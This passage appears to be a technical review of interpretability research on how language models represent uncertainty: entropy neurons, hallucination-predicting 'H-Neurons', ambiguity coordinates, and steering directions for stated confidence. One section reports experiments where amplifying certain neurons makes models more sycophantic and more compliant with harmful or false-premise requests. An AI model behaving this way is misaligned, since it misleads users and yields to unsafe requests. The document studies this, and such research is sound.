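Dravid and colleagues suggest that networks represent the most important features in dedicated neurons and spread the rest over shared neurons. As a network grows, more features get dedicated neurons, but the number of features in superposition grows faster. The recurring neurons also became more selective in larger networks, meaning that their output weights favoured fewer tokens. This measure doesn't suit entropy neurons, which hardly favour any tokens, and the study doesn't count them separately. Its results give some reason to expect that larger models still have identifiable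 neurons for widely useful functions, which could include regulating entropy.

### What is localised

Control over output entropy is unusually localised in GPT-2 Small because one neuron's output is large enough to change the length of the whole residual stream. But ten neurons that each added 1.73 along the same null-space direction would have the same effect, adding 17.3 in total and halving the logits. Attention heads can also write to the null space. The final normalisation depends only on the combined result, so a model could spread this control across many units without any change to the later steps.

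The two accounts therefore fit different stages of the same process. Several layers detect that the text is repeating, a few neurons in the last layer respond by writing into a shared subspace of about a dozen dimensions, and the normalisation then rescales every logit. Studying only the last layer would support the single-neuron account, but the neurons' inputs come from a more distributed computation.

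Entropy neurons don't provide a general representation of whether an answer is correct. Shrinking all the logits equally treats true and false answers alike, and neuron 11.2378 is most clearly linked to repetition, which can occur in true and false text. Output entropy can also be high just because several wordings are possible, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", so a neuron can raise it without making the answer less likely to be correct.

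Stolfo and colleagues describe output entropy and closeness to token frequencies as rough proxies for confidence, and they did not test question answering or reasoning. Kumaran and colleagues likewise see these neurons as adjusting the output rather than computing the confidence that a model later puts into words. To show that an entropy neuron represents correctness, researchers would need to find that its activation separates right from wrong answers to new questions, including questions with the same output entropy.

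## Neurons selected by sparse probes for hallucination and ambiguity

Researchers noticed entropy neurons because of their odd output weights and then worked out what they do. Several other studies start instead from a behaviour, such as giving a false answer, and train a sparse probe to find the units that best predict it. The probes select very few units, sometimes fewer than ten out of hundreds of thousands, which seems to strongly support the single-neuron account. Follow-up work has confirmed that such small sets can detect errors, but it has also found that the particular neurons are partly interchangeable and that silencing them changes little.

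### The search for H-Neurons

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for neurons associated with hallucination, which here means a plausible but false answer. Their units are MLP neurons. The search had four steps:

1. The researchers sampled ten answers to each of many TriviaQA questions. They kept 1,000 questions that the model got right every time and 1,000 that it got wrong every time without declining to answer.
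2. They used another model, GPT-4o, to mark the words that contain the answer itself, such as "Paris" in "The answer is Paris".
3. They calculated how much each neuron contributed to the output of its MLP block, averaged over the answer tokens and, separately, over all the other tokens.
4. They trained an L1-penalised probe to separate the answer tokens of false answers from everything else, including the answer tokens of correct answers.

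The formula for the third step is

contribution = (length of n · w_out) / (length of the block's whole output)

For example, a neuron that adds a vector of length 3 to a block output of length 60 has a contribution score of 0.05. The score does not depend on direction, so a neuron gets the same score whether it adds or subtracts its output vector.

The H-Neurons are those with positive weights in the probe, so a larger contribution from them predicts a false answer. Gao and colleagues chose the penalty strength that maximised the sum of the probe's accuracy and the model's TriviaQA score with the selected neurons suppressed. This favours neurons that can be suppressed without lowering the TriviaQA score, so if the score stays intact when H-Neurons are suppressed, that is partly a result of the selection method.

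The sparse probes selected between 0.001% and 0.035% of each model's neurons. In Llama-3.1-8B, they selected 0.002% of about 459,000 neurons, or roughly nine.

### Detecting false answers

The researchers tested the probes on new TriviaQA questions and, without retraining, on three other sets: general questions from the web (NQ-Open), biomedical questions (BioASQ), and questions about things that don't exist, such as who makes a made-up medicine. They compared each probe with one trained on the same number of randomly chosen neurons. The table gives accuracy in percent, with H-Neurons first and random neurons second.

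| Model | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | BioASQ | Invented entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 78.4 / 61.7 | 71.5 / 56.1 | 75.5 / 59.4 | 91.1 / 80.9 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 81.0 / 61.1 | 71.3 / 56.8 | 69.5 / 52.8 | 86.6 / 57.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 76.9 / 62.0 | 70.7 / 59.7 | 71.0 / 56.0 | 71.9 / 56.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 83.6 / 65.2 | 68.6 / 58.5 | 72.0 / 61.8 | 95.9 / 58.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1 / 56.1 | 63.3 / 53.0 | 66.0 / 52.9 | 43.1 / 50.6 |
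| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7 / 68.4 | 67.2 / 58.9 | 74.3 / 66.9 | 96.7 / 69.6 |

On the three sets of real questions, H-Neurons beat random neurons by 7 to 20 percentage points in every model. This shows that the selection worked, but almost any sensible way of choosing neurons should beat choosing them at random. Comparing H-Neurons with a probe that uses all the neurons would be a harder test, and would show how much of the signal lies outside the selection.

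In Llama-3.3-70B, a random 0.001% of the neurons reached 68.4% on TriviaQA. Guessing would score 50%, because the test sets had equal numbers of true and false answers. If only a few dedicated neurons carried the signal, a random handful should miss them and do about as well as guessing. Some information about correctness therefore seems to be spread widely, as the population account predicts.

Llama-3.1-8B is an exception to the general pattern. On invented entities, the probe's accuracy was 43.1% with H-Neurons and 50.6% with random neurons. Gao and colleagues nevertheless describe the advantage of H-Neurons as consistent across all models and settings. The signal may have reversed, or the probe's cut-off may have been in the wrong place for this kind of question. Accuracy can't distinguish these possibilities, but AUROC could, because it doesn't depend on a cut-off.

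The high scores on invented entities are also hard to interpret. Any confident answer about a medicine that doesn't exist is false, so the acceptable responses are presumably refusals. A probe could score well just by distinguishing answers from refusals.

The training data raises a similar concern. It contains only questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong, so the probe may just have learned to tell hard questions from easy ones.

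The signal seems to predate post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant. When Gao and colleagues applied the probes unchanged to the corresponding base models, the probes still ranked false answers above true ones much more often than chance. The H-Neurons' weights had also changed less than most during post-training, especially in Mistral-Small.

### Turning the neurons up and down

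To see what H-Neurons do, Gao and colleagues multiplied their activations by factors from 0 (silenced) to 3 (tripled). They then measured how often each model went along with something it should have resisted:

- *False premises.* The model answers a question about the colour of a cat's feathers without pointing out that cats have none.
- *Misleading context.* The model repeats false information that the prompt contains.
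- *Sycophancy.* The model gives a correct answer, the user expresses doubt, and the model switches to a wrong one.

A fourth test measured compliance with harmful requests. In all four tests, compliance generally rose with the scaling factor. The average slope was about 3.0 for the three smaller models and 2.4 for the three larger ones. If these are percentage points per unit of scaling, compliance was about 9 and 7 points higher, respectively, when the neurons were tripled than when they were silenced. The rise was not always steady; Gemma-3-4B became more sycophantic at first and then less so as the factor increased.

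Gao and colleagues conclude that H-Neurons encode *over-compliance*, a tendency to give users what they seem to want even when the result is untrue or unsafe. On this view, a model that invents an answer is complying with the expectation that it will answer.

If H-Neurons encode a tendency to answer, they carry something other than confidence, because a model could be very unsure of an answer and still have a strong tendency to give one. But this reading depends on the scaling experiments, because the probe's training data contrast right answers with wrong ones and contain no refusals. The researchers report no random-neuron control for those experiments, and tripling the activations of any equally active set of neurons might make a model worse at spotting false premises or refusing requests. In the misleading-context test, the prompt tells the model to answer from the text provided, so a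 model that does so is following instructions.

### Would the same neurons be selected again?

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B and its medical variant MedGemma 4B, training a separate probe for each dataset. They kept only questions with ten correct answers or none. Unlike Gao and colleagues, they counted refusals as wrong, so some of their "hallucinated" examples may be questions the model declined to answer.

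The detection result replicated. With two to nine neurons per probe, the AUROC for Gemma was 0.811 on TriviaQA, 0.974 on BioASQ and 0.628 on NQ-Open. MedGemma's scores were slightly lower, but the datasets ranked in the same order.

Cavus and colleagues say that their results on TriviaQA and BioASQ exceed the original ones, but they compare the distance of an AUROC from 0.5 with a difference in accuracy between two sets of neurons. Their balanced accuracy, which gives true and false answers equal weight, is closer to the original measure. For the Gemma model used in both studies, it was 71% on TriviaQA (77% in the original study), 92% on BioASQ (originally 71%) and 63% on NQ-Open (originally 71%). The BioASQ score may be higher because they trained on BioASQ, whereas the original probe was trained only on TriviaQA.

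The team then ran three checks on whether Gemma's selected neurons were special. For TriviaQA, they used a separate run of the search, which selected ten neurons.

| Dataset | Neurons selected | Neurons with a close correlate outside the selection | Average overlap between resampled selections | Neurons also in the dense probe's top ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 10 | 7 | 0.47 | 1 |
| BioASQ | 8 | 8 | 0.69 | 2 |
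| NQ-Open | 4 | 4 | 0.45 | 0 |

Nineteen of the 22 selected neurons had at least one close correlate, meaning an unselected neuron with an absolute correlation above 0.7 with the selected one. An L1 penalty selects more or less arbitrarily among near-duplicates, so some of these 19 could easily have been replaced by other neurons.

How easily one neuron can stand in for another depends on how strongly they are correlated. The selected neurons' correlations with their closest correlates ranged from 0.613 to 0.973. Two neurons with a correlation of 0.973 share about 95% of their variance and are almost interchangeable, but at 0.7 they share only about half. The contribution formula may also inflate the correlations, because all the neurons in a layer have the same divisor and their scores rise together whenever the block's total output is small. Counting close correlates for randomly chosen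 neurons would show whether 19 out of 22 is unusual.

The second check repeated the search on five resampled versions of the data. The overlap between two selections is the number of neurons in both divided by the number in at least one. An overlap of 0.47 between two sets of ten means they share six or seven neurons. Selections share six or seven of eight neurons for BioASQ, and two or three of four for NQ-Open.

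Cavus and colleagues call this only moderate stability, but the overlap is far greater than chance would produce among 348,160 neurons. The resampled sets draw on the same questions, so entirely new data would probably give less overlap. The result falls between the two accounts, since a core of neurons tends to reappear while the rest change with the sample.

For the third check, they trained a dense probe, which penalizes squared weights and keeps all the neurons. Only 0% to 25% of the H-Neurons were among its highest-ranked neurons. Redundancy can explain the low overlap. Suppose ten near-identical neurons should together get a weight of 1. The dense probe gives each about 0.1, so all ten rank below an unrelated neuron with a weight of 0.2, even though the group matters more. The sparse probe gives most of the weight to one of the ten. The low overlap shows that probe weights are a poor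 guide to which individual neurons matter, with either penalty.

Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, found similar instability in five other models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. When they retrained each probe with different random seeds, the average overlap between the sets of selected neurons was 0.467, close to the figure for TriviaQA above. Asking models to reason step by step before answering also changed which neurons were selected. On general questions, the number of selected neurons fell from 131 to 55 in one model and rose from 71 to 171 in another.

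### Silencing the selected neurons

The neurons could be partly interchangeable for a probe but still important to the model. Cavus and colleagues tested this by setting the activations of Gemma's nine TriviaQA neurons to zero. The share of correct answers fell from 0.496 to 0.472, compared with 0.482 when they zeroed the same number of random neurons in the same layers.

The drop is 2.4 percentage points, only 1.0 point more than for random neurons, or about five answers out of 500 questions. The team's statistical test (p < 0.001) compares silencing H-Neurons with leaving the model alone. It doesn't test the difference from random neurons, which is what matters for the single-neuron account.

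The evidence from MedGemma is even weaker. Silencing its seven BioASQ neurons lowered accuracy from 0.486 to 0.477, while silencing random neurons raised it to 0.504, a change twice as large. Cavus and colleagues interpret the drop as a causal effect that random neurons don't reproduce. That is literally true, but silencing random neurons can evidently shift accuracy by at least as much.

The fall in accuracy after silencing H-Neurons is also odd, because if these neurons cause false answers, silencing them might be expected to raise accuracy. Over-compliance could explain the fall, because a less compliant model might decline some questions it would have got right, and the scoring counts refusals as wrong. But then amplifying the neurons should have raised accuracy, whereas doubling their activations lowered it slightly in both models, to 0.490 in Gemma and 0.467 in MedGemma. The researchers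 note that they did not check whether the interventions damaged the models' general abilities.

Vaddi and Vaddi found no statistically significant effect on the rate of wrong answers when they silenced or amplified H-Neurons in three models, using 200 new questions from each of six domains. Silencing the neurons changed the rate by 0.19 percentage points, and amplifying them threefold changed it by 0.06. The paper describes H-Neurons as markers of hallucination that have too little influence to control it.

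These results don't directly contradict the original experiments, which measured compliance rather than factual accuracy. A few neurons could affect whether a model challenges a false premise without affecting whether it recalls a fact. For factual accuracy, though, the ablation results fit the population account better. Alternatively, these neurons may have no effect on the model's answers and only reflect an error that arises elsewhere.

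### Why transfer looks good in one study and poor in another

Vaddi and Vaddi trained separate probes on six kinds of task and tested each probe on all of them. The average AUROC was 0.783 within a domain but 0.563 across domains, not much better than guessing. The gap appeared in all five models and ranged from 0.16 to 0.29.

Cavus and colleagues had more success in Gemma:

| Trained on | Tested on TriviaQA | Tested on BioASQ | Tested on NQ-Open |
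|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.811 | 0.868 | 0.721 |
| BioASQ | 0.626 | 0.969 | 0.646 |
| NQ-Open | 0.684 | 0.809 | 0.702 |

The average AUROC was 0.827 on the training dataset and 0.726 on the others, so the drop was about half as large. On NQ-Open, the probe trained on TriviaQA did slightly better than the one trained on NQ-Open.

The difference most likely comes from the choice of tasks. All three of Cavus and colleagues' datasets consist of questions with short factual answers, so a wrong answer usually means that the model failed to recall a fact. Only one of Vaddi and Vaddi's six domains, TriviaQA, is like this. In the others, models have to identify the holding of a legal case, label the sentiment of financial news, answer school science questions, make moral judgements or decide whether a piece of code has a security flaw. Vaddi and Vaddi count any wrong label as a hallucination.

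A probe can predict such errors without detecting anything like doubt. Suppose a model almost never labels financial news "neutral". Most of its errors will then be on neutral sentences, so a probe can predict them by recognising neutral sentences, which would not help it spot false answers about history. If a model calls nearly all code flawed, most of its errors will be on flawless programs. Six probes labelled "hallucination" could therefore each learn a different variable.

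Different biases in the datasets could also explain why some probes did worse than chance. In Nemotron-4B, a probe trained on code had an AUROC of 0.210 on moral judgements. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that the same neurons signal errors in one domain and correct answers in another. But a probe that detected some property of the input would also score below chance if that property accompanied errors in one dataset and correct answers in the other. Some test sets were also small, with as few as 26 examples.

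Code was the hardest domain, but the overall result holds without it, with averages of 0.823 within a domain and 0.590 across domains. The best transfer was between law and science, at 0.698 in one direction and 0.722 in the other. Vaddi and Vaddi attribute this to shared logical reasoning, but both are multiple-choice tasks, so the shared format may be enough to explain it.

The two studies also measured contributions differently. Vaddi and Vaddi multiplied each neuron's activation by the length of its output weight vector but didn't divide by the block's total output. Their scores therefore keep the activation's sign and vary with the size of the block's output, which may differ between tasks.

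Even between factual datasets, the probes' rankings transferred better than their thresholds. The NQ-Open probe had an AUROC of 0.809 on BioASQ but a balanced accuracy of only 54%, because its threshold was wrong for the new questions. The BioASQ probe's balanced accuracy on the other two sets was 50%, which is chance level. A poorly placed threshold could also explain Llama-3.1-8B's poor result on invented entities.

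The selected neurons transferred less well than the probes did. In Gemma, TriviaQA and BioASQ had four neurons in common, TriviaQA and NQ-Open had one, and BioASQ and NQ-Open had none. Yet the NQ-Open probe ranked BioASQ answers well. Cavus and colleagues interpret this as the two probes picking up different parts of one widely spread signal.

The best candidate for a dedicated neuron is neuron 4146 in layer 16. The probe selected it for TriviaQA and BioASQ in Gemma and for BioASQ in MedGemma. The probe may just be picking it often from a group of correlated neurons, and Cavus and colleagues propose silencing it alone to test this.

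### Single coordinates that detect ambiguous questions

A question such as "Who was the president in 1989?" should leave a model unsure however much it knows, because the question doesn't name a country. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, report that one to three units are enough to recognise such questions. They call these "Ambiguity-Encoding Neurons", but the units are coordinates of the residual stream, averaged over all the tokens in the question, not MLP neurons.

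The researchers used two datasets, AmbigQA and SituatedQA, that pair ambiguous questions with clearer versions. They trained a probe on all the coordinates in layer 14 and ranked the coordinates by the size of their weights. They then added random noise to the top-ranked coordinates to find how many had to be disrupted for the probe's accuracy to fall most. The number was one in Mistral 7B, one in Gemma 7B and three in LLaMA 3.1 8B, and each model's coordinates were the same for both datasets.

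New probes that used only these coordinates were 89% to 97% accurate, compared with 91% to 97% for the full probes. They also transferred well between the two datasets. A few coordinates are therefore enough to tell the two kinds of question apart. The noise test doesn't show that the model relies on them, because the noise went into the probe's input and not into the running model.

The steering experiments did change the running model, by pushing its activations towards those typical of abstention, which includes refusing and asking for clarification. They used ambiguous questions that the model had answered directly before steering, so its abstention rate started at 0%. The table shows the percentage of questions on which the model abstained after steering, with AmbigQA first and SituatedQA second.

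| Coordinates changed | Mistral 7B | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The selected one to three | 18.0 / 23.8 | 52.0 / 50.4 | 13.2 / 11.6 |
| Top 50 | 27.4 / 32.8 | 54.6 / 62.6 | 20.0 / 16.0 |
| Top 100 | 38.4 / 35.4 | 58.2 / 74.0 | 28.8 / 17.6 |
| All | 68.8 / 73.6 | 62.8 / 93.2 | 53.6 / 56.8 |

In LLaMA, three coordinates produced 83% of the full effect on AmbigQA and 54% on SituatedQA. In Mistral and Gemma, the single coordinate produced only 20% to 32% of the full effect, and even the top 100 fell well short. In these two models, one coordinate is therefore almost enough to recognise an ambiguous question, but producing most of the change in behaviour takes many more.

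Zhang and colleagues emphasise that the gain per coordinate is ten to a hundred times higher for the selected coordinates. This measure favours small sets because it divides by the number of coordinates. The changes also differed in size, because each coordinate receives only its own share of the steering vector.

### Ambiguity or question length?

At least one of these coordinates also has enormous values at a few tokens, typically the first one. It is number 2070 in Mistral-7B, which Zhang and colleagues' probe selected for ambiguity. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that language models have a few such coordinates. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest value is about 10,000 times the median. These values hardly vary with the input, and the model seems to use them as constants.

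If a coordinate has nearly the same large value at the first token of every question and is close to zero at all other tokens, that value can't encode ambiguity, but the coordinate's average over tokens depends on the question's length. For example, a first-token value of 300 gives an average of about 30 in a question of 10 tokens and 25 in one of 12. The clear questions in both datasets are usually longer than the ambiguous ones because they contain the missing detail, as in "Who was the president in 1989 in Russia?". A probe on this coordinate might therefore be measuring length.

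This assumes that the large value occurs at only one token. Sun and colleagues found that in Mistral it can also occur at punctuation and at words such as "and". But *House of Cards* (2024) reports that when the input begins with the special start-of-text marker, the large value occurs at that marker and no longer at the first punctuation mark. The timing is also consistent with this explanation, since Mistral's large values appear in layer 2 and the ambiguity probes reached nearly their full accuracy before layer 5.

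Zhang and colleagues tested their probes on 1,000 TriviaQA questions, which are mostly unambiguous, and the probes classed 89% to 98% of them as clear. But TriviaQA questions tend to be long, so a length detector would probably pass this test too. Comparing questions of equal length, or leaving the first token out of the average, would show whether the probes rely on length. Length may explain only part of their accuracy.

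Steering such a coordinate is also risky. In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) found that setting the massive activations in Mistral-7B-v0.3 to zero raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5 to about 26 million, where higher perplexity means worse prediction. Replacing the activations with their averages had no measurable effect. The model depends heavily on these values, but not for information about the particular input. Steering the coordinate might therefore make a model abstain by disturbing a constant that many later computations use.

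The direction of the push mattered, so general disruption probably isn't the whole explanation. When Zhang and colleagues reversed the push on questions where the models had abstained, 17% to 56% of the responses became direct answers. Pushing in the original direction on such questions left at least 92% of the abstentions unchanged. The coordinates therefore have some specific influence on whether a model answers, even if the probe selected them for the wrong reason.

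### Units that predict semantic entropy

Other researchers have searched for units that track semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning varies across several sampled answers. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes linear probes that predict whether semantic entropy will be high or low from a model's hidden states (the residual stream at a given layer). Training requires no answers marked right or wrong, because the labels come from the model's own samples. Once trained, the probe replaces the compute-heavy sampling.

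In *Semantic Entropy Neurons*, Han, Kossen and colleagues used an L1 penalty to make these probes sparse. A very small set of units predicted semantic entropy as well as the full probes did, and intervening on those units changed the semantic uncertainty of the model's answers. The paper calls them "hidden-state neurons". They are most likely coordinates of the residual stream, like the ambiguity units, since the original probes read hidden states. The match with the full probes is equally consistent with a redundant code and a sparse one.

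These units and H-Neurons needn't be the same neurons, even if both searches succeed. If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, its semantic entropy is zero, so a semantic entropy probe should treat the question like one that the model always gets right. The H-Neuron search uses such a question as an example of hallucination.

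## Directions that control how certain an answer sounds

The searches for H-Neurons and ambiguity units begin by selecting a few units. Other studies use the whole residual stream, find the direction along which confident and doubtful cases differ, and shift activations along it. This can make a model hedge, refuse to answer or state a different number, but it doesn't establish whether the model itself represents its confidence along that direction.

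### Building the direction

Ji and colleagues searched for a direction that controls how doubtful an answer sounds. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B on short factual questions from TriviaQA, NQ-Open and PopQA. They prompted each model to hedge if it was unsure. A larger Llama model then rated how doubtful each answer sounded, from 0 to 1.

For the questions with the most doubtful and the most confident answers, the researchers recorded the residual stream at the last token of the question, before the model had written anything. In each layer they calculated

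d = (average activation for doubtful questions) − (average activation for confident questions)

r = d / (length of d)

This method is called difference in means. To steer the model, the researchers added αr to each activation x. A positive α made the answers sound more doubtful, a negative α made them sound more confident, and larger magnitudes of α had larger effects in all three models. Qwen was the least sensitive. Its activations are longer, so adding a vector of the same length changes them proportionally less. From the middle layers onwards, the three question sets gave similar directions, and the TriviaQA direction also steered answers on the other two sets.

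A language model both chose the examples and scored the results, which could have made the finding circular. The team therefore built a second direction by measuring how closely answers resembled typical expressions of uncertainty, such as "I simply don't know", and this direction had the same effect.

Ji and colleagues conclude that a single linear feature governs expressed uncertainty, but they used a separate vector for each layer, 17 in the Llama model. The direction may also reflect refusal more than hedging. Under the rating instructions, refusals scored 1, the maximum for doubt, while an answer that began "I'm not really sure about this, but I think" scored only 0.4. In the main experiment on reducing errors, the doubtful examples were questions with an average score of at least 0.9, so almost all the answers to them must have been refusals.

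### Fewer confident errors, more refusals

Making every answer more doubtful would not be useful, so Ji and colleagues set the strength separately for each question:

α = (semantic entropy, rescaled to 0–1) − (expressed doubt)

They set negative values to zero and capped large ones. A model whose sampled answers vary a lot (0.8) but express little uncertainty (0.1) gets a push of 0.7, the difference between the two. The table shows the percentage of each kind of response before and after steering, averaged over the three question sets. It omits false answers that the model hedged.

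| Model | Confident false answers | Correct answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.4 → 22.3 | 48.5 → 46.4 | 19.1 → 27.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 46.9 → 29.1 | 45.3 → 43.4 | 7.8 → 21.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1 → 34.6 | 35.7 → 34.9 | 16.2 → 22.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 29.7 → 23.5 | 64.1 → 62.9 | 6.1 → 10.1 |

Confident false answers fell by about 30% on average in relative terms. In Llama-3.1-8B they fell by 10.1 percentage points, but only 3.4 of those came from hedging. The other 6.7 came from the model giving fewer false answers and refusing more often.

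The extra refusals were fairly well targeted. Before steering, 60% of the answers that Llama-3.1-8B gave were correct. If steering had turned answers into refusals at random, the 8.8-point rise in refusals would have reduced correct answers by about 5.3 points, but they fell by only 2.1. This was largely because semantic entropy determined which answers to push.

In one example, hedging turned into refusal as α increased. Asked which river bounds Manhattan besides the Hudson and East Rivers, the model correctly named the Harlem River. With α at 0.14 or 0.70, it said it was unsure but still gave the right name. At 1.4, it said it could not verify the name.

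Random vectors also reduced confident false answers. In Llama-3.1-8B, they lowered the rate on TriviaQA from 23.3% to 20.1%, which was most of the reduction achieved by the real direction (to 19.0%). The real direction had a clearer advantage on NQ-Open (from 40.2% to 26.2%, compared with 35.2% for random vectors) and PopQA (from 33.7% to 21.6%, compared with 28.8%). Random vectors may have helped just by disturbing the model on questions where its answer was unstable. But they hardly changed how doubtful the wrong answers sounded, so the evidence that the real direction controls expressed doubt is stronger than the TriviaQA reduction suggests.

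### Stated confidence and accuracy

Miao and Ungar asked base models to rate from 0 to 100 how likely they were to solve a problem, without solving it. They used 11 versions of the prompt to get a wide range of ratings for each problem. In one version they told the model to assume it was probably wrong, and in another they told it to trust its reasoning. For each problem, they subtracted the average activation for ratings below 25 from the average for ratings above 75, then averaged these differences across problems.

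Comparing activations within each question rules out topic and difficulty as explanations. The two groups differ in the wording of their prompts, so the comparison doesn't control for wording, although Miao and Ungar say it does. The vector may therefore partly represent an instruction to be cautious.

The average stated confidence changed roughly linearly with steering strength. In the table, a strength of 0.5 means that the steering vector is half as long as the average activation in that layer.

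| Push | Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA | Mistral-7B on MATH | Qwen2.5-7B on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.75 | 17.8 | 23.1 | 52.6 |
| −0.50 | 26.8 | 51.4 | 54.3 |
| −0.25 | 30.6 | 57.2 | 56.3 |
| None | 48.1 | 64.7 | 60.2 |
| 0.25 | 56.5 | 64.7 | 61.4 |
| 0.50 | 71.2 | 88.6 | 62.8 |
| 0.75 | 87.7 | 99.0 | 64.1 |

A vector built only from maths problems also worked on trivia and general knowledge, strongly in Llama and Mistral but weakly in Qwen. Vectors from the base models also changed the ratings of the post-trained versions. These interventions are very large, and the paper does not compare them with random vectors of the same length.

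Miao and Ungar also trained a probe to predict how often a model would get each question right over 50 attempts. In Qwen, its predictions correlated at 0.80 with actual accuracy, although the prompt never mentioned confidence. This probe was nearly perpendicular to a probe for stated confidence. When they instead computed the two directions from differences in means, the cosine between them depended on the prompt. It reached +0.26 when the model only had to rate its confidence, and −0.63 when it also had to solve the problem.

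They call this change "reasoning contamination" because they think solving a problem disrupts the model's assessment of itself. But the joint prompt asked for the rating first, and the activations came from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The change must therefore have come from the prospect of solving the problem, or simply from the different prompt.

Probes and differences in means can give different directions because a difference in means measures how activations change with confidence, while a probe finds the weights that best read confidence from them. Suppose one coordinate equals confidence plus topic, and a second equals topic alone. If topic is unrelated to confidence, the difference in means between confident and unconfident activations points along (1, 0). But the best probe subtracts the second coordinate from the first to cancel out the topic,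 so its weights are (1, −1), 45 degrees away. A cosine between "the confidence direction" and "the accuracy direction" therefore means little without the method and the prompt used to find each one.

Removing whole sets of directions gives stronger evidence that the signals for accuracy and stated confidence are separate. After Miao and Ungar removed the ten best directions for predicting accuracy, a new probe for stated confidence kept 96% to 99% of its explained variance. When they removed the ten best directions for stated confidence, the accuracy probe kept 72% to 96%.

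Miao and Ungar adjusted the model's stated confidence by using the accuracy probe to choose a target for each maths problem, then steering the model's rating towards it. This reduced expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. The error fell from 14.9 to 3.7 percentage points in Llama, from 35.1 to 3.3 in Mistral and from 36.0 to 10.7 in Qwen. Because the probe supplied the target and steering only got the model to state it, these results don't show how the model normally produces its ratings.

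### Confidence as readiness to commit

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested whether a model's stated confidence reflects its readiness to stand by its answer rather than the answer's accuracy. The design borrows from experiments that measured how long rats would wait for a reward. A model answered a question, then rated its confidence in a separate prompt. Later it saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or abstain.

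Across eight models, stated confidence predicted abstention better than it predicted correctness, with an average AUROC 0.16 higher. Kumaran compared it with log-probability confidence, the rescaled probability that the model gave to its chosen option, which predicted both outcomes about equally well.

Stated confidence could predict abstention better than correctness even if it were only a noisy estimate of correctness. This would happen if the model abstained whenever its confidence fell below a threshold. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that log-probability confidence could predict. Across eight combinations of model and dataset, the remainder predicted abstention with a median AUROC of 0.64 and correctness with a median of 0.49.

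Kumaran takes this as evidence of a separate commitment signal, since pure noise should predict neither abstention nor correctness. That argument holds only if the noise affects the report but not the decision to abstain. If both relied on the same mistaken estimate of correctness, the errors in that estimate would also predict abstention but not correctness. The result does show that the report and the decision share an influence that has little to do with whether the answer is correct.

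Probes of Gemma 4 31B support this. A probe using activations from just after the answer, before the model was told it could abstain, predicted with an AUROC of 0.94 whether the model would later abstain. A probe for correctness reached only 0.66, and the two probes' directions were almost perpendicular.

Kumaran then built two directions from differences in means, one for stated confidence (s) and one for log-probability confidence (p). In the layers that best predicted abstention, their cosine was 0.35 to 0.48. He split them into a shared direction, halfway between the two, and two separate parts. If s and p are unit vectors, the separate part of stated confidence is

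s′ = s − (s · p) p

Swapping s and p gives p′, the separate part of log-probability confidence. He steered along the two separate parts but not along the shared direction. He applied the push at the moment of decision and made it 12% as long as the activation.

Pushing towards low confidence along s′ made Gemma 4 abstain more often. Pushing towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model already abstained on only about 15% of questions. Steering along p′ also changed the abstention rate. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) had earlier used a confidence vector to change how often a model abstained. Kumaran did not steer along separate parts in Gemma 3 27B because the two directions were closely aligned (cosine about 0.80), which makes the parts harder to interpret.

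Kumaran concludes that a direction unique to stated confidence carries its own commitment signal. A simpler explanation is possible, because s′ is perpendicular to p but not to the shared direction. For example, if p = (1, 0) and s = (0.4, 0.92), with a cosine of 0.4, then s′ points along (0, 1), p′ points along (0.92, −0.4), and the shared direction is (0.84, 0.55). A push of length 1 along either s′ or p′ moves the activation 0.55 along the shared direction. A model that used only the shared direction to decide whether to abstain would therefore respond to both pushes.

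The steering experiment is consistent with either one confidence variable or two, so the evidence for two comes mainly from the behavioural results and the probes. A better test would steer along vectors perpendicular to the shared direction and compare the effects with those of random vectors of the same length.

### A circuit for overconfidence

The studies above show the effect of pushing along a direction, but not which parts of the model normally write to it. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) traced high stated confidence to its sources in two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B.

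Each model answered a question and then rated its confidence in the answer from 0 to 99. When it had confidently given a wrong answer, the researchers replaced it with the correct one and asked for a new rating. They kept cases where confidence fell sharply. To measure confidence before the model wrote a number, they subtracted the average logit for low ratings (0 to 30) from the average for high ratings (70 to 99).

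They then scored each connection between components roughly as

score = (change in the first component's output) × (effect of a small change in the second component's input on the confidence measure)

where the first change is the difference between the original and the replaced answer. Adding up the scores of a component's connections gives its total. In Qwen, the highest-scoring components were nearly all MLP layers between 24 and 35, out of 36 layers. In Llama they included middle and late MLP layers, two attention heads in layers 13 and 14, and several early MLP layers. But replacing the output of most of these early layers one at a time had no effect on confidence.

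For each model, at least eight of the top ten components were the same between any two of PopQA, NQ-Open and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Removing the 3,000 highest-scoring connections, less than 0.6% of the total, reduced the confidence measure by 74% to 79% on PopQA and NQ-Open.

Ten components are still far from the single-neuron account, because each MLP component is a whole layer. Nine of Qwen's top ten on PopQA are MLP layers with 11,008 neurons each, which adds up to about 99,000 neurons, a quarter of the model's total. By comparison, the search for H-Neurons selected about nine individual neurons in a larger model.

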